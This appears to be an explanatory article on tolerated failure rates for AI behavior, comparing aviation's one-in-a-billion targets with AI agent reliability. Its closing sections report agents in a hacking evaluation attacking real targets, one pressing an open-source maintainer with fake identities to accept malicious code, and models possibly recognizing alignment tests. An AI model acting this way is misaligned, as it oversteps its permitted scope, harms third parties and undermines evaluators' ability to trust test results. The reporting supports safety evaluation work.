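# Tolerated failure rates as a standard for AI behavior

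## From never acting badly to acting badly only so often

A tolerated failure rate is a stated limit on how often an AI system may act badly and still meet a standard. An action is bad if the people who set the standard would judge it harmful or unacceptable, whatever its cause. For example, a chatbot might give a stranger someone else's account details, or a coding agent might delete a customer's database. The zero-harm standard is stricter and requires that the system never take a bad action.

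Other branches of engineering have worked with tolerated failure rates for decades. Aircraft designers aim for no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), aviation certification sorts hazards into classes from minor to catastrophic and gives each class a target failure probability, with the lowest probabilities for the worst failures. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, definitions that leave no room for a failure rate are easy to find.

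### From "well" to "always"

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, published a set of such definitions in 2020. He calls an agent impact aligned if it does not take actions that we would judge to be bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic. The definition includes no frequency, so on a literal reading one bad action in ten years would disqualify the agent.

Hubinger then divides the problem into two parts. An agent is intent aligned if the best possible pursuit of its apparent goal would be impact aligned. In other words, it would do nothing bad if it never made a mistake. It is capability robust if it performs well on that goal even in situations unlike those it was trained on. He argues that a model with both properties "will actually always take aligned actions".

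The step from "well" to "always" is a problem because performing well is a matter of degree. An assistant that handles 999 requests in a thousand exactly as a flawless version of itself would is performing well by any ordinary measure, but on the remaining request it may do something the flawless version never would. A high score on the goal doesn't rule out harmful acts either, because a single one may lower the score very little. One reader of Hubinger's post complained that the definition left it unclear what counts as "well", and gave the example of an AI researcher with good aims who unwittingly builds a dangerous system. Another expected performance to rise smoothly with more computing power, data and model capacity, which also suggests that there is no natural point at which mistakes stop.

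There are two ways to repair the inference. If "well" means "perfectly", the conclusion follows, but only because one of the premises now assumes the zero-harm standard. If "well" means something weaker, the conclusion can only be that the agent takes bad actions no more often than some stated rate, in a specified kind of situation. This imprecision matters little for Hubinger's purpose, which was to sort the problems of alignment into parts, but it matters a good deal to someone who has to decide whether a particular system is fit to release.

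### Two readings of zero harm

"Never takes a bad action" can mean that the system takes no bad action during its working life, or that no possible input would make it take one. A system could meet the first, weaker requirement by luck, or because its operators keep dangerous inputs away from it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the weaker reading in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might feign good behavior during training to gain power later. He asks whether such systems will seek power in problematic ways on any of the inputs they will actually receive. He calls avoiding this an "importantly lower bar", and adds that even a scheming system could in principle meet it if people control its capabilities, options and incentives in the right way. On this reading, good behavior depends on both the system and its surroundings, so a change in the surroundings can end it.

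The stronger reading faces a difficulty that Carlsmith has acknowledged in other work. For any system, someone could construct a physically possible situation in which it causes a catastrophe because it makes a mistake or is deceived. He therefore restricts his own strict standard to behavior that comes from faults in the system's objectives, but the definition of a bad action used here has no such restriction. Even a medical assistant with the best objectives may recommend a harmful dose if it receives a convincingly forged laboratory report. The stronger reading of zero harm thus looks unachievable for any system that acts on outside information.

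A tolerated failure rate relaxes the weaker reading. It limits how often the system acts badly on the inputs it actually receives, but it doesn't limit how the system would behave on the worst input someone could devise.

### The five parts of a target

A tolerated failure rate, such as "less than one time in a thousand", is usable as a standard only once five things are settled. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives an example that includes all five. The example is a customer-support system that reads a restricted account summary and the company's policy documents, answers billing questions and can recommend passing the case to a person, but cannot change anything in the account.

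| Part | What it settles | Zhao's example |
|---|---|---|
| Class of bad action | Which actions count, and how severe they must be | Failures of severity 3 or higher, which might include materially wrong billing guidance or disclosure of private account information |
| Unit of exposure | What stands in the denominator of the rate | One billing-dispute conversation |
| Number | The maximum frequency | 2.5 percent |
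| Input distribution | The mix of requests and situations | The demands of a specified population of customers, with their frequencies |
| Period and confidence | How long the claim holds, and how strong the evidence must be | A stated validity window with limits on changes; a one-sided 95 percent upper confidence bound |

The 2.5 percent is hypothetical, and Zhao does not recommend it for any real service.

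The number loses its meaning if any of the five is left out. Without the class of bad action, a low rate may not be reassuring. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a system can be reliable but unsafe if its rare failures are catastrophic, and safe but unreliable if it fails all the time but never does serious harm. Without the unit of exposure, there is no rate, since forty incidents could come from a thousand conversations or ten million. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) complain in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that published reports of AI incidents rarely record how much the systems were used, so the counts cannot be converted into rates.

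A failure rate depends on the distribution of inputs as well as on the system, which people easily forget because the rate sounds like a property of the system alone. If input x makes up a share D(x) of everything the system receives, and the system responds to x with a bad action with probability q(x), the failure rate is the sum of D(x) × q(x) over all inputs. Changing D can therefore change the rate even if the system stays the same. In an evaluation that Zhao cites, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9 percent on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2 percent on another. If nine-tenths of a user's questions resemble the easier test and the rest resemble the harder one, a weighted average puts the error rate at about 13 percent. If the proportions are reversed, it is about 41 percent.

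The standard includes a period and a confidence level because systems change and evidence is finite. A developer may alter the model, its instructions or the documents it consults, and Pan and colleagues hold that the evidence for a reliability claim is valid only while the conditions of use stay materially the same. Confidence is separate from the failure rate, though the two are easy to confuse in a claim such as "97.5 percent reliable with 95 percent confidence." In Zhao's example, the 2.5 percent is how often the service fails, and the 95 percent is how far the assessor can trust that estimate.

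The word "rate" can also mean three different things. A design target is the rate engineers aim for. An upper limit is the highest rate the standard allows, and a prudent designer sets the target some way below it. A measured rate is the number of observed failures divided by the exposure. Zhao's 2.5 percent is an upper limit, and because the rule applies it to the upper confidence bound, the measured rate must be well below it. In a test of 1,000 independent conversations, a system with 16 serious failures (1.6 percent) would pass, but one with 17 would not.

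### Expected counts, chances and nines

Let p be the probability that one use of the system ends in a bad action, and n the number of uses. The expected number of bad actions is np. Each use is safe with probability 1 − p, so if the uses are independent, all n are safe with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one bad action is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a system fails once in a million uses on average and people use it a million times, the expected number of failures is one, but the chance of at least one failure is 63 percent. If many companies each ran such a deployment, about 37 percent would see no failure, 37 percent would see exactly one, and 26 percent would see two or more, for an average of one. A company that wanted only a 1 percent chance of any failure in a million uses would need a failure rate of about one in a hundred million.

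Failure rates this small are awkward to say and easy to misread. In *Nines of safety*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2021) proposed measuring them in nines, a unit engineers already used for the uptime of online services. The number of nines is −log₁₀(p), where p is the failure rate, so success rates of 90, 99 and 99.9 percent have one, two and three nines, and 98 percent has about 1.7. Each additional nine divides the failures by ten. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million queries, which would produce 1,000 failures at three nines and 10 at five.

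The number of nines needed depends on the consequences of failure. In the discussion under his post, Tao observed that we use weather forecasts that may be wrong a quarter of the time, which is 0.6 nines, but most of us would refuse to board an aircraft with only three nines of safety.

He also remarked that the number of nines against a given risk depends on how many people face the risk and for how long. As a rule of thumb, repeating an activity n times removes log₁₀(n) nines, so going from a day to a year removes about 2.6. A system with four nines of safety per day has roughly 1.4 per year, or about a 4 percent chance of failure. "Five nines" with no unit of exposure could therefore describe an excellent system or a poor one.

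The rule is crude, as Tao warns. It breaks down when failure becomes likely. For the million uses above, it gives zero nines, meaning certain failure, when the true chance is 63 percent. It also assumes that the repetitions are independent. Tao's counterexample is a workforce in which most people are trained and never fail at a task, while the rest are untrained and always fail. If one worker in a hundred is untrained, a worker picked at random has a 1 percent chance of failing once. If that same worker does the task a hundred times, the chance of at least one failure is still 1 percent, whereas the formula for independent trials would give 63. The expected count np is still correct, since there is still an average of one failure per hundred tasks, but each worker now fails either every time or never.

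Nines make it easy to add up precautions, again assuming they fail independently. A filter that catches nine in ten bad outputs adds one nine, reducing a failure rate of one in ten thousand to one in a hundred thousand. It adds less if it tends to miss the same cases the model gets wrong.

### Why people relax the standard

On this scale, the zero-harm standard amounts to infinitely many nines. Tao advises people to aim for as many nines as they can reasonably expect and "not to demand an infinite amount".

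One reason is that a system can reach zero bad actions by doing nothing. A model that declines every request never gives harmful advice, but it is useless, and declining may itself be the bad action when a person depends on an answer. Usefulness and caution can conflict in practice. Zhou and colleagues, whose study Zhao cites, found that language models adapted to follow instructions were correct more often than others, but also avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers that sounded plausible. A standard that counts only bad actions would favor the model that avoids more questions, however much its refusals hurt people with harmless requests.

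Another reason is that no amount of testing can confirm a failure rate of zero, because a system with a small enough rate would usually pass the same tests without a failure. Even measuring a small rate above zero takes many samples. Kim and colleagues calculate that measuring a rate of one in a hundred thousand to within a standard error of one in a million takes about ten million samples.

Another reason to tolerate some failures is that preventing more of them has drawbacks. Google Cloud's *Set realistic targets for reliability* advises engineers not to aim for 100 percent uptime, and treats the gap between 100 percent and the target as an "error budget" that they can use to take risks and try new things. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter by Google's engineers published by O'Reilly, argues that past a certain point, more reliability makes a service worse for its users, because it slows new features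 and raises costs, while users hardly notice the gain amid failures of their own phones and networks. This argument applies only partly to AI behavior. Extra caution also raises costs and reduces usefulness, but failures of users' phones and networks don't mask harms such as a leaked medical record.

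## How aviation sets its failure targets

Aviation regulators also had to decide how much reliability to require when one failure can kill hundreds of people. Their limit of one in a billion per flight hour applies separately to each failure condition that could bring down an aircraft. A failure condition is a dangerous state of the aircraft, such as the loss of all cockpit instruments in cloud, regardless of which faults cause it.

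### Where one in a billion comes from

Before the 1950s, aircraft systems were simple enough for regulators to write rules about individual parts. *Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) quotes an early code that required guards on chain sprockets so that the chain could not jam. Automatic landing systems, which arrived in the early 1960s, had too many connections and dependencies for such rules. Regulators began to specify a level of safety instead, and left designers to show by analysis and tests that their systems met it.

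The figure itself goes back to the certification of Concorde, the supersonic airliner. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recounts the history in its guidance for manufacturers. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the British Civil Aviation Authority reasoned in these steps:

1. Severe accidents happen about once in a million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. About 10 percent of them result from hazards in the design of the aircraft's systems.
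3. The systems of the new aircraft, taken together, should therefore cause a severe accident less than once in ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.
4. The aircraft has no more than a hundred failure conditions in its systems that could be catastrophic.
5. An equal share of 10⁻⁷ for each of the hundred is 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one in a billion.

Only the first step rests on anything like a measurement, and it is accurate only to the nearest power of ten. Vincent starts from a different figure, roughly four accidents per million hours worldwide in the 1970s, which would put the rate for systems at four per ten million hours. He arrives at the same 10⁻⁷ because regulators wanted the new objective to improve on the record. The 10 percent in the second step was a rough estimate, and the third step is a policy choice that new aircraft should be no more dangerous than existing ones.

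The British authority assumed a hundred failure conditions because proving that all the hazards together stayed below 10⁻⁷ would have meant analyzing every one and adding up the results, which the FAA calls "an onerous and somewhat impractical task". With a fixed limit for each condition, the engineers who design the brakes can check their own failure conditions without waiting for everyone else's analysis. But the total isn't guaranteed to stay below 10⁻⁷. If an aircraft had 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at its limit, every condition would pass, but the aircraft's systems would cause three times as many accidents as the third step allows.

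The same arithmetic gives a looser limit for the smallest airplanes. In guidance from 2011, the FAA put the rate of fatal accidents in restricted visibility at about one in ten thousand flight hours for single-engine airplanes under 6,000 pounds. It again attributed about 10 percent of these accidents to the airplane's systems, but assumed only about ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions. The limit for each condition is therefore 10⁻⁶ per hour, a thousand times looser than for an airliner. Larger classes of small airplane have limits of 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸, and commuter airplanes have the airliner's 10⁻⁹. The limits depend on how safe each class of aircraft already was and how complicated its systems are, rather than on a general judgment about how much risk a passenger should bear.

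The FAA has kept the Concorde values because it considers aircraft designed under them acceptably safe. That is a better justification than the original arithmetic, but it supports the certification method as a whole, and the values are only one part of that method.

### Worse outcomes must be rarer

One in a billion is the strictest of the four limits that the FAA sets for failure conditions of different severity.

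| Class | Typical effects | Permitted frequency in words | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable: one or more times in the life of each airplane | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, physical distress, possibly injuries | Remote: not expected in the life of each airplane, but possibly several times across a number of airplanes of the type | 10⁻⁵ |
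| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote: possibly a few times in the life of all airplanes of the type | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable: not expected in the life of all airplanes of the type | 10⁻⁹ |

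The FAA sets no limit on the rate of failures that don't affect safety, such as a broken entertainment screen. Manufacturers don't have to calculate a probability for minor failures either, because the FAA regards ordinary industry practice as good enough.

Each step up in severity divides the limit by a hundred. If a hazardous and a catastrophic failure condition both occur at their maximum allowed rates, they contribute the same expected harm only if the catastrophe is a hundred times worse. Catastrophic is the top class, and the FAA counts two deaths as "multiple", so an accident that kills two people and one that kills five hundred fall under the same limit.

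The FAA defines a failure condition's average probability per flight hour as the number of times the condition is expected to occur in the life of all airplanes of the type, divided by their total flight hours. This average would be misleading for a failure that matters only during landing. A ten-hour flight has only one landing, so dividing by ten would make the failure look ten times rarer. In such cases the FAA applies the limit to each flight.

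### The limit over the life of a fleet

Suppose a manufacturer sells 5,000 aircraft of one type, and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 25 years. Together they fly 375 million hours. If a catastrophic failure condition has a rate exactly at the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the expected number of occurrences over the life of the type is 0.375. If occurrences are independent, the chance of at least one is about 31 percent.

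This roughly fits the verbal definition of extremely improbable, "not anticipated to occur" in the life of all airplanes of the type, because the condition will more likely than not never occur. But accepting a chance of nearly one in three is a loose reading of those words. Because data on component failures are imprecise, the FAA may go further and accept a calculated value up to three times the limit. For the same fleet, that would mean 1.1 expected occurrences and about a two-in-three chance of at least one.

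If the aircraft type had a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, all at the 10⁻⁹ limit, it would suffer an average of 37.5 catastrophic failures in 25 years, or one every eight months. The FAA warns against using the limits this way and says they do not represent its accident-rate goals or expectations. They are meant for judging one failure condition at a time, and a design in which every condition only just passed would be a poor one.

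The verbal definitions and the numerical limits also diverge as the fleet grows. In this fleet, a single hazardous failure condition at its limit of 10⁻⁷ would occur 37.5 times on average, although the verbal definition allows only "a few" occurrences. A fixed rate per hour permits more failures when more aircraft fly, so a requirement that a failure should not happen in the life of the type demands a lower rate for a larger fleet. When the two conflict, the verbal definition takes precedence. The FAA says that meeting 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure condition can occur.

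### No single failure may be catastrophic

The number also comes second to an older rule. Designers must assume that any single part can fail during any flight, however unlikely that is, and no such failure may be catastrophic. A manufacturer therefore cannot win approval for a critical valve by showing that it fails only once in ten billion hours, because the aircraft must be able to survive the valve's failure. When Concorde's designers first worked under this rule, the British standard set no probability for an individual catastrophic failure condition, only the 10⁻⁷ for all of them together.

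A catastrophe then requires at least two failures, and their probabilities multiply. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a backup pump has already failed unnoticed, and the main pump fails once in a million flight hours. The chance of losing both is 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶, or one in a billion per hour. The FAA uses the same figures to show how the probability of a hidden failure followed by a second one can meet the limit.

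The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. If both pumps draw power from the same cable, the relevant probability is that of the cable failing. The FAA therefore treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer shows they are independent. Its examples of common causes include fluid leaks, local fires, a sensor that supplies data to several systems, and mistakes in design, manufacturing or maintenance. Manufacturers must look for these shared causes in separate studies, one of which examines equipment installed close together.

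The rule makes the numbers easier to trust. Engineers can compare a rate of one failure per million hours with the service records of many similar parts, but no practical amount of testing could confirm a rate of one per billion hours for a single part. Two modest estimates and an argument that the parts fail independently are easier to check than one extreme estimate, although that argument can still be wrong.

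The FAA makes an exception for failures so implausible that any knowledgeable person would conclude they would not happen, but manufacturers may not use probabilities to show that a failure qualifies. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), which the 2024 circular replaced, says that service experience without the failure may be extensive but "can never be enough" to show this either.

### Software gets rigor instead of a rate

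Multiplying probabilities works for parts that wear out or break at random, but software does neither. A programming error is present from the first flight and takes effect whenever the triggering conditions arise, in every aircraft that runs the program. Installing the same program on a second computer doesn't protect against the error, because both copies contain it.

In 1988 the FAA said that its methods did not in general apply directly to software, because it was "not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" left after development and testing. The FAA no longer uses that sentence, but it still handles such errors through the development process. It says that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible or impractical, and allows manufacturers to rely on development assurance, a planned program of checks to find and correct errors in the requirements, design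 and implementation. The checks must be more rigorous when a malfunction would be more dangerous.

The FAA's guidance for small airplanes uses levels of development rigor, from A (the highest) down to D, alongside the numerical limits. For a primary system whose failure would be catastrophic, the lightest single-engine airplanes typically need level C and commuter airplanes level A. The required level rises as the permitted probability of failure falls, but developing a program to level A does not give it a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, or any official failure rate.

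Aviation also leaves other risks without a numerical target. The FAA considers it infeasible to put probabilities on the errors of pilots and mechanics, so manufacturers must show that the tasks they rely on these people to perform are reasonable. It also exempts certain emergency-exit and evacuation equipment from the probability limits, because evacuations vary too much to determine the odds, and instead asks for particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations. Its definition of external events, such as lightning and bird strikes, excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts.

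An AI model is more like the cases for which aviation sets no numerical failure target than like a pump. It is software, it is used in situations too varied to list, and some users will try to make it fail. People who cite one in a billion as a precedent for AI are using a number that aviation applies to hardware.

### A failure target for an image detector

Some engineers nevertheless want to give learned components a failure probability. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) works through the example of a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a restricted area of an airport. A camera on the aircraft films the scene ahead, and a neural network looks for No Entry signs in each image.

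Pai allows a failure probability for the network because its inputs vary, even though the network does not. The network always gives the same answer to the same image, so it doesn't fail at random as a worn part might. But over a given distribution of images, it gets a certain share wrong in the long run, and that share can serve as its failure probability.

The target depends on how severe a failure would be. The warning backs up pilots, who are already supposed to watch for the signs, so a malfunction counts as minor and its limit is 10⁻³ per flight hour. Engineers then divide that limit among possible causes with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to the faults that could produce it. After an adjustment for the two signs that an average flight encounters, the detector's share is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, which means it may miss a sign about once in 5,000 times.

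As the aircraft approaches a sign, the network processes 12 images, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. The system fails to report a sign only if the network misses it in seven or more images. If each image has the same chance p of a miss, and the misses are independent, the probability of this failure is the sum of C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ for i from 7 to 12, where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12.

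Setting this probability equal to 2 × 10⁻⁴ gives p of about 0.124. Pai leaves a margin and requires the network to miss the sign in at most 10 percent of images. At that rate the system would overlook about one sign in 20,000, well within its limit. Pai also sets a tolerable miss ratio of 0.187 for each set of 12 images, or just over two misses. This ratio is the average number of misses plus one standard deviation, divided by 12.

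Missing no more than one image in ten seems suspiciously easy for a network to achieve. Most of the calculated safety comes from assuming that misses are independent. Even if the limit were ten thousand times stricter, the same formula would only require p to fall from about 12 percent to about 3 percent. But the 12 images show the same sign, from the same camera, within a few seconds, so glare that hides the sign in the first image probably hides it in the next one too.

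In the worst case, the network might miss one sign in ten in all 12 of that sign's images and recognize the other signs in every image. Its miss rate per image would be exactly 10 percent, as required, but the system would overlook one sign in ten, which is 500 times its limit.

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but argues that engineers can still use the assumption to set requirements, as long as they don't use it to verify that the system meets them. To verify the system, they would have to test it on realistic, correlated images and check the limit for the whole component as well as the limit per image. These tests would expose the faulty network described above. The requirement per image therefore doesn't secure the safety objective by itself, even though Pai derived it from that objective. Convincing evidence would have to come from many complete approaches to signs.

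Testing the requirement per image already takes a lot of data, even though it supports a target for a minor failure, the least demanding of aviation's four limits. Pai calculates that a test needs 26,393 independent images that represent actual use to estimate the miss rate to within 1.2 percentage points, with at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of a larger error. The calculation leaves out false alarms, which Pai says makes the requirements too optimistic. The miss rate may also change if the airports, weather or signs differ from those in the test.

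### From aircraft to AI models

AI developers could adopt the severity classes with little change. A company that runs a medical assistant might tolerate a confusing explanation in one conversation in a thousand but a dangerous dosing recommendation in only one in a million. It could also divide a limit among causes, as aviation does. If it allowed half of the dangerous recommendations to come from misread patient records and half from errors in the model's medical knowledge, each cause would have a limit of one in two million conversations, and separate teams could work on the two causes.

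But dividing the total requires a list of what can go wrong. Aircraft engineers compile this list in a functional hazard assessment, where they ask what would happen if each function of the aircraft stopped working or worked incorrectly. Wheel brakes, for example, can fail to engage, engage too weakly or engage when they shouldn't. Engineers may overlook something, and the FAA relies on experienced judgment to make the list complete, but the functions are known in advance. A general-purpose AI model has no fixed set of functions, because its users keep finding new ones. Its developer could reserve part of the total for failures that nobody has thought of, but would have no obvious way to estimate how often they occur.

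AI models also lack the physical wear that makes hardware failure rates useful. Two pumps from the same factory usually wear out at different times, so one can back up the other. Two copies of a model have the same weaknesses, so a request that causes a mistake in one is likely to cause it in the other. The copies may not make the mistake on the same occasion, because many models generate text partly at random. A different model or a human reviewer could be a better backup.

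Finally, an aircraft's safety assessment assumes that the airline will operate and maintain it according to approved procedures, and a manufacturer that modifies the design must examine whether the assessment still holds. Users of an AI model follow no approved procedures and may connect it to new tools or give it new kinds of work the day after its release. Vincent writes that even aviation has no systematic process for checking that the assumptions in a safety assessment stay valid throughout an aircraft type's operational life. He proposes continually re-examining those assumptions using the data that modern aircraft record in service. An AI developer would need to re-examine its assumptions more often, since a model's uses can change within weeks.

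## What counts as a failure, and per what

Aviation can count failures per flight hour because an hour in one airliner is much like an hour in another. AI systems have no such unit. A chatbot answers a question in seconds, while a coding agent may work on one task for two days, so "one failure in a thousand" could mean one in a thousand answers or one in a thousand days of work. Each common unit suits some uses and gives a misleading failure rate for others.

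| Unit of exposure | Where it fits | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Token (a word or part of a word) | Comparing amounts of text or computation | A long-winded model looks safer, because harmless words fill the denominator |
| Response | Single answers, such as a dosage recommendation | It misses harm that builds up over many replies |
| Conversation | Advice and customer support | One conversation may have two messages and another two hundred |
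| Task | Agents that work toward a goal | One task may take a minute and another a week |
| Agent-hour | Agents that run continuously | A slower agent looks safer |
| User-week | Harm to particular people | A person who asks one question counts the same as one who chats all day |

### Converting between units

Suppose an agent has a 0.1 percent chance of a bad action at each step, and a task takes 1,000 steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing the task without a bad action is 0.999^1000, or 37 percent. The agent's failure rate is therefore 0.1 percent per step and 63 percent per task. It averages one bad action per task overall, and about 1.6 in the tasks that have any.

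Some agent runs are now so long that the choice of unit makes an enormous difference to the failure rate. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, asked two OpenAI models to break into a simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours.

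If each model took one bad action in every ten runs of this length, GPT-6.2 Astra would take one per 154 hours, or one per 731 million tokens, and GPT-6 Astra would take one per 426 hours. GPT-6 Astra would look almost three times as safe per hour only because it works more slowly.

### Do agents have a half-life?

Converting a rate per step into a rate per task is easy if every step carries the same risk. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed that this is roughly true of AI agents. He used data from METR, a research organization that had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning. METR measured the length of each task by how long it took a person, and found the length at which each agent succeeded half the time.

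In Ord's model, an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. If the agent's half-life is h, its chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h). An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of its one-hour tasks, a quarter of its two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of its four-hour tasks. The unit of exposure is a minute of human work, however long the agent takes.

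In Ord's model, an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and 99 percent of the time on tasks about one-seventieth as long. Each additional nine, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, divides the task length by about ten. METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks and 80 percent of the time on 15-minute tasks. Ord's model predicts 19 minutes for the 80 percent rate, a difference he considers within the margin of error.

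A constant risk would make sense if a long task were a chain of small ones and an agent rarely recovered from a mistake in any of them. Ord found that his curve fitted the data about as well as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two. But he didn't run a formal statistical test to compare them, and he called the evidence "merely suggestive". People didn't seem to follow the same pattern. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and more than 20 percent of those that took 12 hours, compared with the roughly 6 percent expected at 12 hours if the risk were constant.

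Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), which credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted the success rate with exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale and k describes how the risk of failure changes during a task. The risk is constant if k is 1, falls if k is smaller and rises if k is larger. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people.

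This makes a big difference for short tasks. If an agent completes half of its one-hour tasks, a constant risk implies that it completes 99 percent of tasks that take a person 52 seconds. With k at 0.6, it would complete 99 percent only of tasks that take about 3 seconds. METR's own formula fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, but gives a task length for 99 percent success that is about 20 times higher. Ord concludes that estimates at this level of reliability are "deeply uncertain".

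Hamilton's result may also reflect the mix of tasks more than what happens during any one of them. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half have a half-life of 10 hours. The agent would complete 74 percent of its 10-minute tasks, 47 percent of its one-hour tasks and 44 percent of its two-hour tasks. Its risk of failure would seem to fall sharply after the first hour, although the risk is constant within every task. The success rate levels off because nearly all the successes on tasks of an hour or more come from the easier kind.

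Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao's preprint *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) proves that curves like METR's and Hamilton's can never rule out a risk that rises during each task. Zhao proposes running the same tasks more than once instead. If the risk is constant, an agent should succeed in both of two attempts at a one-hour task as often as it succeeds in a single attempt at a two-hour task. If it succeeds in both one-hour attempts more often than that, the second hour of the longer task must be riskier than the first.

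When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling risk. For the five leading models in an older release, the risk appeared to rise. In a newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. On tasks that METR had timed with real people, none of the ten leading models clearly showed a rising risk. The test assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued for another hour. If longer tasks are harder in other ways, the risk might only seem to rise.

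A developer who needs a failure rate for ten-hour tasks should measure it on ten-hour tasks, because the data don't yet support estimating it from the rate on one-hour tasks.

All these curves count unfinished tasks rather than bad actions. An agent that gives up on a software bug has failed at its task but may have harmed nobody. A safety standard should count it as a failure if an agent fixes the bug by breaking into a stranger's computer, even though the agent completed its task.

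### One incident in several units

AISI ran into this second kind of failure in July 2026. It had asked agents to break into a simulated network and given them open internet access to download tools. Some of them targeted real people and organizations instead. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but a human reviewer refused.

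AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, which is 8 percent of runs, or 0.16 actions per run. But the rate varied widely among the seven models tested. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3 percent). The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. The 8 percent therefore depends on the mix of models AISI tested, and would have been higher if more of the runs had used Mythos 5.

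The count of 19 depends on how AISI divided up what happened. AISI says that the actions were not separate incidents and came mainly from one sustained effort by one agent. Counting efforts would give a much smaller number, and counting only confirmed real-world harm would give zero, since AISI found none. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

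People could also disagree about which actions were unsanctioned. OpenAI points out that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. These facts help explain the behavior, but a bad action counts as a failure whatever its cause.

These figures cannot be converted into a rate per hour of ordinary use, because AISI had turned off the filters that developers use to block hacking, and most users never ask an agent to break into a network. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behavior is in other settings.

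### When the tests look for trouble

AISI then built a simulation to measure how often models would repeat the worst of this behavior. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) counts attempts to deliver malicious code to an open-source project outside the task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports such attempts in 29.2 percent of runs by GPT-6 Astra, 6.3 percent by GPT-5.6 Sol and none by GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios.

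Souly and colleagues had chosen conditions likely to produce such attacks. They asked a language model to write 100 scenarios and told it what kinds of situation tended to bring out the behavior. Most scenarios began with a summary of earlier failed attempts at a hacking challenge. The internet seemed to be available by accident, the filters were off, and other language models simulated the results of the agent's actions. The researchers ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns. Language models also judged the runs, using instructions that the researchers had checked against human reviews.

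A small change in these conditions greatly reduced the failure rate. In the ten scenarios that had most often produced bad behavior from Astra in early tests, it attempted the full attack in 26 of 50 runs (52 percent). The researchers then added one sentence to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." With that addition, the same model attempted the full attack in 4 of 49 runs (8 percent).

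Converting 29.2 percent into a rate for ordinary use would require knowing how often people give Astra a nearly impossible hacking task with the internet open and the filters off, and whether Astra behaves the same way outside a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the evaluation on eight models. In 89 percent of Astra's runs, its output included a statement that the results of its actions were fabricated. A model that treats everyone involved as fictional may attack more readily, which would make the measured rate too high.

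The opposite error is also possible. In the same follow-up, Mythos 5 attempted the full attack in 60 percent of runs, while two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, attempted it in 0.3 percent and 0 percent, respectively. But the newer models were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the drop comes from better behavior and how much from recognizing the test.

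The failure rate here also depends on what counts as a failure. GPT-5.5 never reached the final stage of an attack, but it sometimes developed and tested one. When it stopped, the main reason it gave was a practical obstacle, such as difficulty creating an account. A standard that counts only delivered attacks would record no failures for GPT-5.5, but that may be due more to its limited abilities than to its restraint. A more capable version could have a higher failure rate even if it were no more willing to attack.

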